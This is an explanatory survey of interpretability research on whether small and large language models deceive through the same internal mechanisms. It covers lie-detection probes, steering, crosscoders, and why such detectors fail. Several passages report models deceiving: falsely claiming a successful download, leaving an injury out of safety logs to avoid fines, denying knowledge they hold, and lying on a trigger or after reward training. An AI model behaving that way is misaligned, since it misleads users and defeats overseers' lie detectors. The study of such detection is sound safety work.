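# Comparing deception-related mechanisms across AI model sizes and training checkpoints

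## What would be compared, and why is it hard?

A language model deceives when its output misrepresents the facts available to it in a way that serves the goal it is pursuing. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reports a successful download after its tool returned an error because the file does not exist. Small and large models both deceive, and interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, want to know whether they do so through the same internal mechanisms.

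Small models tend to be poor liars. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, told Qwen 2.5 models to argue for wrong answers to exam questions. A judge model counted 66.5% of the attempts as deceptive for the model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 79.2% for the one with 14 billion. More capable models also deceive without being told to. In the long, multi-step tasks that Xu and colleagues built, nine frontier models deceived in 1.5% to 58% of cases, even without added pressure or incentive. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play two-player games in which they could send the other player a message, and the better reasoners misdescribed their own moves more often. But *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that larger open models tended to deceive less on harmless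 prompts, though size accounted for only about a third of the variation.

Suppose researchers have a model of 2 billion parameters that lies clumsily when told to, and they build a detector for its lies or work out how it produces them. Would the detector or the explanation be of any use for a far larger model that lies well and unprompted? The persistence hypothesis is that stronger models use the same internal mechanism for deception as weaker ones, and the change hypothesis is that they use a different one. If the persistence hypothesis holds, researchers can do much of their work on deception in small models, which are cheap to run and easy to analyze.

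### Activations, features and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation for each token. Most of the work below uses activations from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70m, a small research model, and usually more in larger models.

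A single number in the vector seldom has a clear meaning, so interpretability researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for a concept. Earlier studies found such a direction for whether a factual statement is true (reviewed in de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*). A model can hold more features than its vector has numbers, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two features that are each either 0 or 1 share a single number *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive *h* means that the first feature is present, and a negative *h* means that the second is. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which seldom happens if each is rare.

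Nobody hands researchers the list of features, so they have to estimate it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for one model by rewriting each activation *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

*f* = ReLU(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc), *x̂* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

The encoder first computes how strongly each feature is present, using ReLU to set negative values to zero. The decoder then scales each feature's direction, called its decoder vector, by that strength and adds the results to give the reconstruction *x̂*. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. A crosscoder is the same device trained on two or more models, layers or checkpoints together, with one shared list of features.

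A linear probe is simpler, but it needs answers labelled as honest or as lies. Researchers collect activations from both kinds of answer, then fit a direction *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w*·*x* + *b* is high for lies and low for honest answers. The probe shows what researchers can read from the activations. To test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, they use steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and check whether the behaviour changes.

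Two measures of lie detectors are common in this literature. AUROC is the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest answer. Balanced accuracy first requires a threshold above which an answer counts as a lie, and then averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. For both, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two can differ widely for the same detector. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested a standard probe on models that they had trained to conceal a hidden behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers. But its median balanced accuracy was only 0.52, because the threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, was poorly placed for detecting these lies.

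### Three kinds of comparison

The easiest comparison is between a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, such as to turn it into a chat assistant. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so a direction that represents a concept in one usually represents nearly the same concept in the other. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites measurements on pairs from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families in which dictionaries from the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations only 7% to 8% worse. The base model's features stayed relevant but fired in different patterns. Fine-tuning can also change the parts of a representation that safety training targets, which may well include those related to deception. Both models are also the same size, so comparing them reveals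 little about the effects of scale.

Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved during training, so an early and a late checkpoint can serve as weak and strong versions of the same model. The Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families have public checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, point out that comparing checkpoints from one training run rules out differences in tokenizer, data or training objective. Ability can grow a lot within a run. Pythia-1B went from near chance to above 90% on a subject–verb agreement test between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training.

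However, the coordinates of a model's activation space drift during training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia-70m run. An SAE explained 91% of the variance in activations at the checkpoint it was trained on. Applied directly to the other checkpoint, it did worse than a constant guess, but after a single rotation of the space it explained 73%. The rotation was about half as large as the one separating two unrelated training runs. This result covers one pair of checkpoints at one layer of a very small model, so the size of the drift elsewhere is uncertain. But Bayazit and colleagues also saw activations in OLMo-1B keep shifting long after accuracy had levelled off.

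Training a fresh SAE at every checkpoint still leaves the problem of matching features between them. Each SAE numbers its features differently, and SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) takes this approach, matching features across seven checkpoints of two Pythia sizes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) treats such matching as error-prone for these reasons and instead fits one crosscoder to all checkpoints.

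Models of different sizes or families are the hardest to compare. Even two models with the same design and data do not share coordinates. McCann took nine copies of Pythia-70m that differed in their random seed and found that the rotation between any two was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. De Varda and colleagues found slightly more order across 12 models. They matched each coordinate of one model to its best counterpart in another and got an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. For two copies of the same model with different seeds, the correlation was 0.30. The correlation was higher than after a random rotation in every pair, so the coordinates are not wholly arbitrary, but the gap is far too small to use a direction from one model unchanged in another.

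A rotation can repair the mismatch only when the two vectors have the same number of dimensions. A 2-billion-parameter model and a much larger one normally differ in width, so translating between them requires a more general map or a crosscoder. They also differ in depth, and researchers must decide which layers correspond. Models from different families usually have different tokenizers too, so an activation at the seventh token in one model has no obvious counterpart in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, had to align stretches of text between Llama and Qwen before they could pair any activations. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) shows that simple maps link the final layers of independently trained models, but the method does not yet work for models whose vocabularies don't overlap.

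Comparing models at their middle layers is a particular worry. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), rotations were used to align five models. At the final layer, the alignment was good enough to find the matching text in another model 91% to 93% of the time, but the method failed in the middle layers. Boxo and colleagues found that their deception probes worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network, where the final-layer result may not hold.

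It is unclear how this mismatch changes as models grow. Two studies offer some evidence, though neither result concerns deception. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that in late layers, larger models from different families agree more closely about which inputs are similar, which mildly supports persistence. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) fitted one crosscoder to three models of increasing size. All three models shared features in their early layers and in their late layers, but the smallest model's middle layers grouped separately from those of the two larger models. They took this as a sign that new representations appear in the middle layers with scale, but called the analysis very preliminary.

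### Four tests of sameness

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature in a single network on six levels, from "some decoder can detect it" to an account that predicts what the network will do under new interventions. A comparison of two models needs only four levels, each more demanding than the one before.

| Rung | Test | Persistence predicts | Change predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared label | Separately trained probes detect lies in both models | Success in both | Success in both is possible |
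| Translated direction | The small model's lie direction, mapped into the large model, detects lies there | Accuracy close to that of the large model's own probe | Accuracy near chance, although directions for other concepts translate well |
| Shared effect | Steering with the translated direction changes how the large model lies | The same change as in the small model | Little change, or a different one |
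| Shared circuit | Corresponding components compute the direction and act on it | The same steps, perhaps stronger | Different or additional steps |

Comparing the accuracy of probes trained separately on each model is the easiest comparison to make, but it establishes the least. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on 31 models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. One type of probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on the small Gemma 4 E2B and 0.91 on the far larger GLM-5.1. Because each model had its own probe, the two probes could be detecting different signals. The probes that Boxo and colleagues trained did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters, but this doesn't necessarily mean the signal is missing, since a linear probe can fail on a feature that a nonlinear decoder detects accurately.

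The hypotheses predict different results when the probe's direction is translated from one model to the other. Researchers run both models on the same neutral text, fit a map between their activations, and use the map to translate the probe's direction. If the probe then fails, the map may be at fault, so the test needs directions for unrelated concepts as a control. Measuring the overall similarity between the two activation spaces can't replace this control, because *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that better alignment between the spaces does not mean better probe transfer.

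The kind of lie has to match too. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared the direction for instructed lies with the direction for spontaneous lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, well above the chance value of 0.01 but well below 1, the value for identical directions. If a probe fails to transfer between a small model that lies on instruction and a large one that lies spontaneously, the cause could be either the difference in size or the difference in the kind of lie.

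A direction can predict lies without causing them, for example by tracking a topic that happens to come up when the model lies. Steering tests whether the direction has a causal effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sycophantic and translated it through a crosscoder, and the translated direction produced similar flattery in Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that causal effects can transfer between model families, but the experiment tested sycophancy rather than lying, and it didn't test transfer across sizes because both models have about 8 billion parameters.

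The highest level of comparison is between circuits, the chains of components that compute a feature and pass it on. The clearest positive example comes from fine-tuning and does not involve deception. A 2024 study cited in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* traced how a model keeps track of which entity has which attribute, and found that the same components did this before and after fine-tuning, but more strongly after. Components do not correspond one-to-one between models with different numbers of layers, so researchers would have to match them by role.

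Each hypothesis could be right about part of the mechanism. For example, a large model might keep the small model's representation that a statement is false and add a computation of what the listener already knows. The translated direction would then detect lies in the large model, but an explanation based on the small model would omit the added computation, which makes the large model good at lying.

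## Is there a single deception signal inside one model?

All four tests assume that a model has a distinct mechanism to compare, such as a single lie direction or lying circuit. Experiments within single models suggest that many kinds of lie share part of their representation. But they also show that lie detectors often respond to the wording of a prompt or reply, which can make the shared part look larger or smaller than it is.

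| Kind of lie | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | The prompt orders the model to deceive | A prompt tells the model to fabricate an answer about a delivery that needed human help |
| Spontaneous | The prompt gives a reason to deceive but no order | An assistant compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury would bring heavy fines |
| Omission | The model withholds a relevant fact | The same assistant leaves the injury out |
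| False denial of knowledge | The model has shown that it knows an answer, then denies it | "I do not know the answer." |
| Trained-in | Fine-tuning teaches the model to lie | A model trained to keep the user's gender secret denies knowing it |

These categories overlap. For example, an omission can be instructed or spontaneous, and the trained-in lie in the table is also a false denial of knowledge.

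### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Much lie-detection research uses instructed lies, although a deployed model usually deceives without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham tested how far the two kinds of deception overlap in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt set a scene and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also ordered an honest answer, a fabrication or an omission. In the spontaneous set, the scene contained a motive to deceive, and a judge model labelled the replies.

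Subtracting the average activation on honest replies from the average on deceptive ones gives one deception direction for instructed lies and another for spontaneous lies. The two directions overlap only partly, with cosines of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Probes transferred between the two sets, though better from spontaneous to instructed lies than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed lies, compared with 1.00 for a probe trained on instructed lies. In the opposite direction, the best transferred probe scored 0.89 on spontaneous lies, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on them. Labels in the instructed set follow the instruction to lie or be honest, so a probe can succeed there by detecting that instruction, which is absent in the spontaneous set.

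The gap was much wider when the probe also had to identify the kind of lie. A probe trained on instructed replies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although it recognized over 99% of honest answers. A probe trained on spontaneous replies correctly classified all of the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions.

Although spontaneous deception produced better probes, its direction steered the model less effectively than the instructed direction did. The difference was clearest for fabrication. On prompts that gave a motive to lie, the judge rated the unsteered replies at 6 out of 100 for fabrication. Adding the instructed direction raised this to 85, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. On prompts that ordered honesty, the instructed direction raised the score from 0 to 78, and the spontaneous direction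 raised it to 22.

The most effective steering directions came from activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. At that position, a probe for spontaneous lies did little better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.53. The instructed and spontaneous directions were also nearly orthogonal there, with cosines of 0.052 for fabrications and 0.008 for omissions. Luikham measured those cosines at layer 35 but steered at layers 19 to 32, so they may not describe the steering directions exactly. Still, the result matters for comparisons between models because two directions might have similar effects on behaviour without pointing the same way.

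### How many kinds of signal?

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of lies on Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained their probes on instruction pairs, a common method in this field. They inserted the same factual statement as the model's reply twice, once after a prompt to be honest and once after a prompt to be deceptive, and the probes learned to tell the two cases apart. They left out the last five tokens so that the probes could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

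Across 2,000 such probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. In a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the lie is about, but the same results could also mean that the probes detect the kind of prompt.

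On ten test datasets, the standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised this to 0.721, and picking the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The last figure is somewhat inflated because Natarajan and colleagues picked each probe using the same data on which they scored it. In a fairer test, they generated new scenarios for 16 types of deception. The probe designed for a type beat the standard probe for 12 of the types and ranked among the top three for 8. This is decent evidence that the type of lie matters, but it doesn't show that there are 16 separate signals. The scores of the 16 probes fell into four groups, and the researchers concede that part of what the probes capture may be a shared signal of deceptive intent.

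### False denials of knowledge

The most striking failure comes from Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito et al., 2025), a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, split into seven datasets. In one dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. A standard instruction-pair probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, far below chance, which means it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

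In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found nearly the same thing in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, where ordinary linear probes scored 0.14 and 0.13 at two depths. They infer that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways. If they are right, a single deception signal is unlikely.

But the wording of the replies offers a simpler explanation. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, point out that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that happened to give denials low scores would have an AUROC far below 0.5, whatever the model represents about lying. The layer also matters. The same probe recipe scored 0.936 at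 layer 40, instead of the original layer 20, but the layer-40 probe still flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's usual threshold.

To remove the influence of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest denials that consist of exactly the same sentence. They tested two kinds of direction, neither of which needs any labelled lies:

- A persona direction is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and when it plays honest ones, such as a fact checker.
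- A knowledge direction compares 60 questions that the model can answer with 60 that nobody can answer, such as unrecorded details of real places. The researchers insert the same denial after every question, so the reply is a lie only when the model knows the answer.

They also scored 1,000 random directions for comparison. Random directions can score well on this test because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and some directions will pick up that difference. The last column gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

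| Model | Best of three persona directions (AUROC) | Knowledge direction (AUROC) | Upper end of random range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

Persona directions clearly beat the random range only on Mistral. On Llama, a persona direction built from characters who deny what they know flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, so it was mostly detecting denials. The knowledge direction did better on Llama and Mistral, barely beat the random range on Qwen, and failed on Gemma. The Gemma result is weak evidence because the test had only 34 lies and matched only the opening sentence of each reply.

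The knowledge direction may well track whether the model knows the answer, but that is different from tracking deception. For example, it scored 0.277 on Gemma's instructed lies. If the direction failed when moved from Llama to Gemma, that would not show that the two models lie by different mechanisms, because it was not a general lie direction in Llama either.

Results are mixed for models trained to lie. On a version of Llama fine-tuned to hide the user's gender, a knowledge direction rebuilt inside that model scored 0.861, slightly above the random limit of 0.824. On Mistral's version it scored 0.440. Al Zami and colleagues also tested models trained to lie when a trigger appears in the prompt. On Llama and Mistral, the original model's activations on the same transcripts already separated the lies from the honest answers, although that model had never learned to lie on the trigger. The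 difference was visible in the text, so these cases provide little evidence about the fine-tuned model's internal state. Such models also may not be lying at all, since Cooney and colleagues found that many do not hold the belief they supposedly deny.

### Depth and the choice of training lies

Moustafa and colleagues also compared probes about 20% and 66% of the way through Mistral's layers. The deeper probe did better when the model tried to convince a user of something false (AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.84), but much worse when the model gave wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions (AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.31). Comparing two models at a single matched depth could therefore show a difference for one kind of lie but not for another.

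The kind of lie used for training affected the results too, but no kind was consistently best. At the shallower layer, exaggerations made the best training data for one dataset, fabrications for another and omissions for a third. A mixture of all three was never the best. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance, so the exact rankings deserve little weight.

### What a probe learns from its prompts

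A probe can also rank lies backwards because its training data don't separate the property it is meant to detect from another one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either the true bit or the bit the model should report, because the two are always the same in those conversations. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the true bit is *a*, its AUROC for the prescribed answer must be 1 − *a*.

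Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. The true bit was clearly still present in the final-layer activations, since a probe trained on both ally and rival examples identified it with an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on ally examples scored 0.006 on the same activations, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model had hidden the truth. The probe trained on both groups had about twice as many examples, and the prompt states the bit outright, so that probe may be detecting a copy of the bit retained from the prompt.

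Retraining a probe for each condition creates a related problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. Retrained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, both probes were perfect on allies, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. If the 14 conditions had been 14 checkpoints, the retrained probes would have made it look as if the model's representation of the truth had changed greatly. But a fixed probe isn't always better. When the model had to work out the bit from a comparison, a probe carried over from the original game fell to 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

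Differences in how reliably models lie can also be mistaken for differences in mechanism. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 when rewards had taught the model to lie and at least 0.985 when instructions made it lie, but the instructed model was also a less reliable liar. In other model families, Jayabahu compared trained and instructed models that both lied to every rival and told every ally the truth, and the difference in the probe's scores disappeared. This is a serious concern for comparisons across scale, because researchers want to compare models that lie badly with models that lie well.

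von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for similar confusions in eight probes from earlier work. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Most of the probes seemed to work on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the false answers all followed a character prompt and the true ones did not. When the researchers placed both after the same character prompt, several probes collapsed. The one from *Did you lie?*, which reads the model's activations as it answers that question, fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

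Many of the probes tracked whether a reply obeys instructions. In one test, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, but the correct sum was in round brackets and a wrong one was in square brackets. All but one of the older probes scored below chance, and that one ranked answers backwards on several other tests.

The same confusion can arise in small models. *Rift* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, probes trained on lies about geography, science or history transferred perfectly between all three subjects. It adds that the probes may have learned the structure of the prompts that produced the lies. If so, the perfect transfer is weak evidence for a general deception signal in the small model and a weak basis for comparing it with a large one.

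### Is there still something to track?

A probe may fail to transfer between two models because the lies are of a different kind, the wording differs or the probe was poorly chosen. Successful transfer may reflect only a shared prompt template. This makes both the persistence and the change hypothesis harder to test, but researchers could still compare models by tracking whatever part of the signal different lies share.

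The best argument for a single signal comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, in which Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize several types of true and false statement, including facts, logical inferences and claims about fictional worlds. These probes transferred well to one another's data but performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the types together, however, did well on each of them, including sycophantic lies. The model therefore had a general direction that probes trained on one type of data had missed.

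They also show that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor measure of how much two probes share. Most of a model's activations vary along relatively few dimensions, and differences in the remaining thousands hardly affect a probe's output. Weighting each dimension by how much the activations vary along it raised the cosine's *R*² for predicting transfer from 0.56 to 0.98. Al Zami and colleagues found a smaller improvement in their own data, from 0.41 to 0.67. Luikham's cosines of about 0.5 therefore show that instructed and spontaneous lies overlap, but not that they share half their mechanism.

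Careful training data can help isolate the common part. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts, but added questions where the prompt demanded a wrong answer, so that truth and obedience no longer went together. On true and false answers given under the same character prompt, the probe scored 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.900 on all three models tested. Pooling data does not always help, however. Al Zami and colleagues built a persona direction from ten families of role-play questions, and it scored 0.881, compared with 0.911 for the best single family.

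The main objection is that one direction can detect every kind of lie even if the model doesn't use the same mechanism to produce them all. Ying and colleagues themselves note that a probe trained on many datasets could add several unrelated signals together. Their steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gives this some support. Most of the directions specific to one type of statement slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, and the test used only factual questions, which may have put the general direction at a disadvantage.

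The common part may not be specific to deception either. The best detector that Al Zami and colleagues tested on Llama, excluding the false denials of knowledge, was a direction separating flattering characters from blunt ones. None of the characters used to build it was deceptive, yet its average AUROC across the remaining datasets was 0.936, compared with 0.917 for their main persona direction. If researchers found such a direction in both a small model and a large one, they would still not know whether the models share a way of lying or only a way of pleasing the user.

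## How does a crosscoder decide which features two models share?

Unlike a probe, a crosscoder doesn't need labelled examples of lying. Researchers train it on two models at once and then check how strongly each model represents each feature. In principle, this could reveal a deception feature that a strong model has and a weak one lacks. However, the original training method can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it, and can also miss features that really are exclusive.

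### One list of features, two decoders

Take two models, A and B, with the same architecture, such as a base model and its chat version. Researchers run the same text through both and record the residual stream at the same layer and token, which gives a pair of activations *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ. An encoder reads both vectors and computes a single strength for each feature *i*:

*fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ*ᴬ·*x*ᴬ + *eᵢ*ᴮ·*x*ᴮ + *bᵢ*)

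Here *eᵢ*ᴬ and *eᵢ*ᴮ are learned vectors and *bᵢ* is a learned offset. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the same strengths:

*x̂*ᴬ = Σᵢ *fᵢ* *dᵢ*ᴬ + *b*ᴬ, *x̂*ᴮ = Σᵢ *fᵢ* *dᵢ*ᴮ + *b*ᴮ

Because the two models share *fᵢ*, a crosscoder treats two representations as one feature if they appear on the same tokens. The decoder vectors *dᵢ*ᴬ and *dᵢ*ᴮ can still differ in length and direction. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method for comparing layers, which required a feature to keep the same direction in every layer.

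Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

*L* = ‖*x*ᴬ − *x̂*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ *fᵢ* (‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖ + ‖*dᵢ*ᴮ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The third, weighted by λ, is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the feature strengths and so discourages using many features at once. The penalty includes the norms (lengths) of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector.

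The penalty adds the norms of a feature's two decoder vectors. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken et al., 2025) identifies this choice as the source of exclusive features. The alternative is to join the two vectors into one long vector and penalise its norm, √(‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖² + ‖*dᵢ*ᴮ‖²). Suppose a feature's norm is 1 in model B and 0.1 in model A. Shortening A's vector to zero lowers the sum by 0.1 but the joint norm by only about 0.005. The summed penalty therefore keeps pushing a short vector towards zero, while the joint penalty hardly affects it.

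After training, researchers sort the features by their relative decoder norm:

*Rᵢ* = ‖*dᵢ*ᴮ‖ / (‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖ + ‖*dᵢ*ᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means the two models share the feature, a value near 1 means it is exclusive to B, and a value near 0 means it is exclusive to A. For more than two models, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) computes each model's share of a feature's total norm, which is 1/*M* for a feature that *M* models use equally. The standard loss doesn't force features into these classes, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that researchers assess exclusivity only after training.

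Papers also use different formulas and cut-offs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive if its relative norm is above 0.95 or below 0.05. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the two norms by the larger one and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. A feature with norms of 1 and 3 has a relative norm of 0.75 but scores 0.83 on this second scale. The second paper's cut-off of 0.9 for an exclusive feature corresponds to a relative norm of only 0.83, so counts of exclusive features from different papers are not directly comparable.

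### The first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in October 2024. They trained one with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms separated the features into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features. Some of the base model's represented conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But these examples were hand-picked, and most exclusive features had no obvious meaning.

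The two decoder vectors of a shared feature nearly always pointed in similar directions, but for a few thousand shared features their correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way, though they had not examined this closely.

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B. Its crosscoder had 16,384 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, half of them from chats. The crosscoder used an average of 81 features per token and explained about 77% of the variance in activations. The replication found the same three groups, with about 225 features exclusive to the chat model and 60 exclusive to the base model. The two decoder vectors of most shared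 features were again closely aligned.

Minder and colleagues later showed that the L1 penalty caused much of the separation between the three groups, so a feature's relative norm is weaker evidence than it first seemed of whether fine-tuning added the feature or it was already there.

### How a shared feature can look exclusive

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that both models represent a concept, with a true strength of 0.2 in model A and 1.0 in model B. To keep the arithmetic simple, fix the feature's activation *f* at 1 and let each decoder vector point in the right direction, so that training only has to choose its norm *d*. For a true strength *s*, the loss is

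(*s* − *d*)² + λ*d*

Setting the derivative to zero gives *d* = *s* − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. The penalty therefore subtracts λ/2 from both norms. With λ = 0.4, the norm in B falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and the norm in A falls from 0.2 to 0. The relative norm is 0.8/(0 + 0.8) = 1, so the feature appears exclusive to B even though A has it too.

| λ | Fitted norm in A | Fitted norm in B | Relative decoder norm |
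|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Nothing about the two models changes from row to row. Only the penalty changes, and the feature goes from mostly B's to entirely B's.

Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. They also describe a second artefact, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for the two models ("latent" is another word for a crosscoder feature). Suppose the concept has a norm of 1 in both models and *f* is 1. A single shared feature incurs a penalty of λ × 1 × (1 + 1) = 2λ. Two exclusive features, one with a decoder vector only in A and the other only in B, incur λ + λ = 2λ. The reconstruction is also identical, so the loss does not favour the shared feature.

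The incentive to decouple is strongest when the models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. A faithful description would need three features, one for the tokens where both models use the concept and one for each model's remaining tokens. Two exclusive features give the same loss with one fewer dictionary entry. Minder and colleagues found signs of this in an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. They identified 109 pairs of features, one exclusive to the chat model and one to the base model, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, while in others they overlapped substantially. The models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

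### Checking with latent scaling

Latent scaling tests whether a feature that looks exclusive to B is really missing from A. Researchers take the feature's strengths *f*(*x*) and its decoder vector in B, and find the multiple β that best fits A's activations:

βᴬ = argmin over β of Σₓ ‖β *f*(*x*) *d*ᴮ − *x*ᴬ‖²

They then fit B's activations in the same way to get βᴮ. The ratio βᴬ/βᴮ is near 0 if the feature is specific to B and near 1 if it is equally present in both models. The comparison with B matters because a feature that A lacks may correlate with features that A has, which would raise βᴬ above zero.

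Minder and colleagues tell the two artefacts apart by calculating the ratio separately for two parts of the activation. The error ratio uses the part that the rest of the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. A high value points to complete shrinkage, because A's activations contain the concept but no decoder vector accounts for it. The reconstruction ratio uses the part that the crosscoder does reconstruct. A high value points to decoupling, because other features already reconstruct the concept in A.

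In the worked example with λ = 0.4, removing the feature leaves 0.2 of the concept unexplained in A and 1.0 in B. The feature's decoder norm in B is 0.8, so the fitted multiples are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 1.0/0.8 = 1.25. The error ratio is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, which is the true ratio between the concept's strengths in A and B. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the chat model only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. This feature would narrowly fail because its error ratio is exactly 0.2.

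### Replacing the penalty

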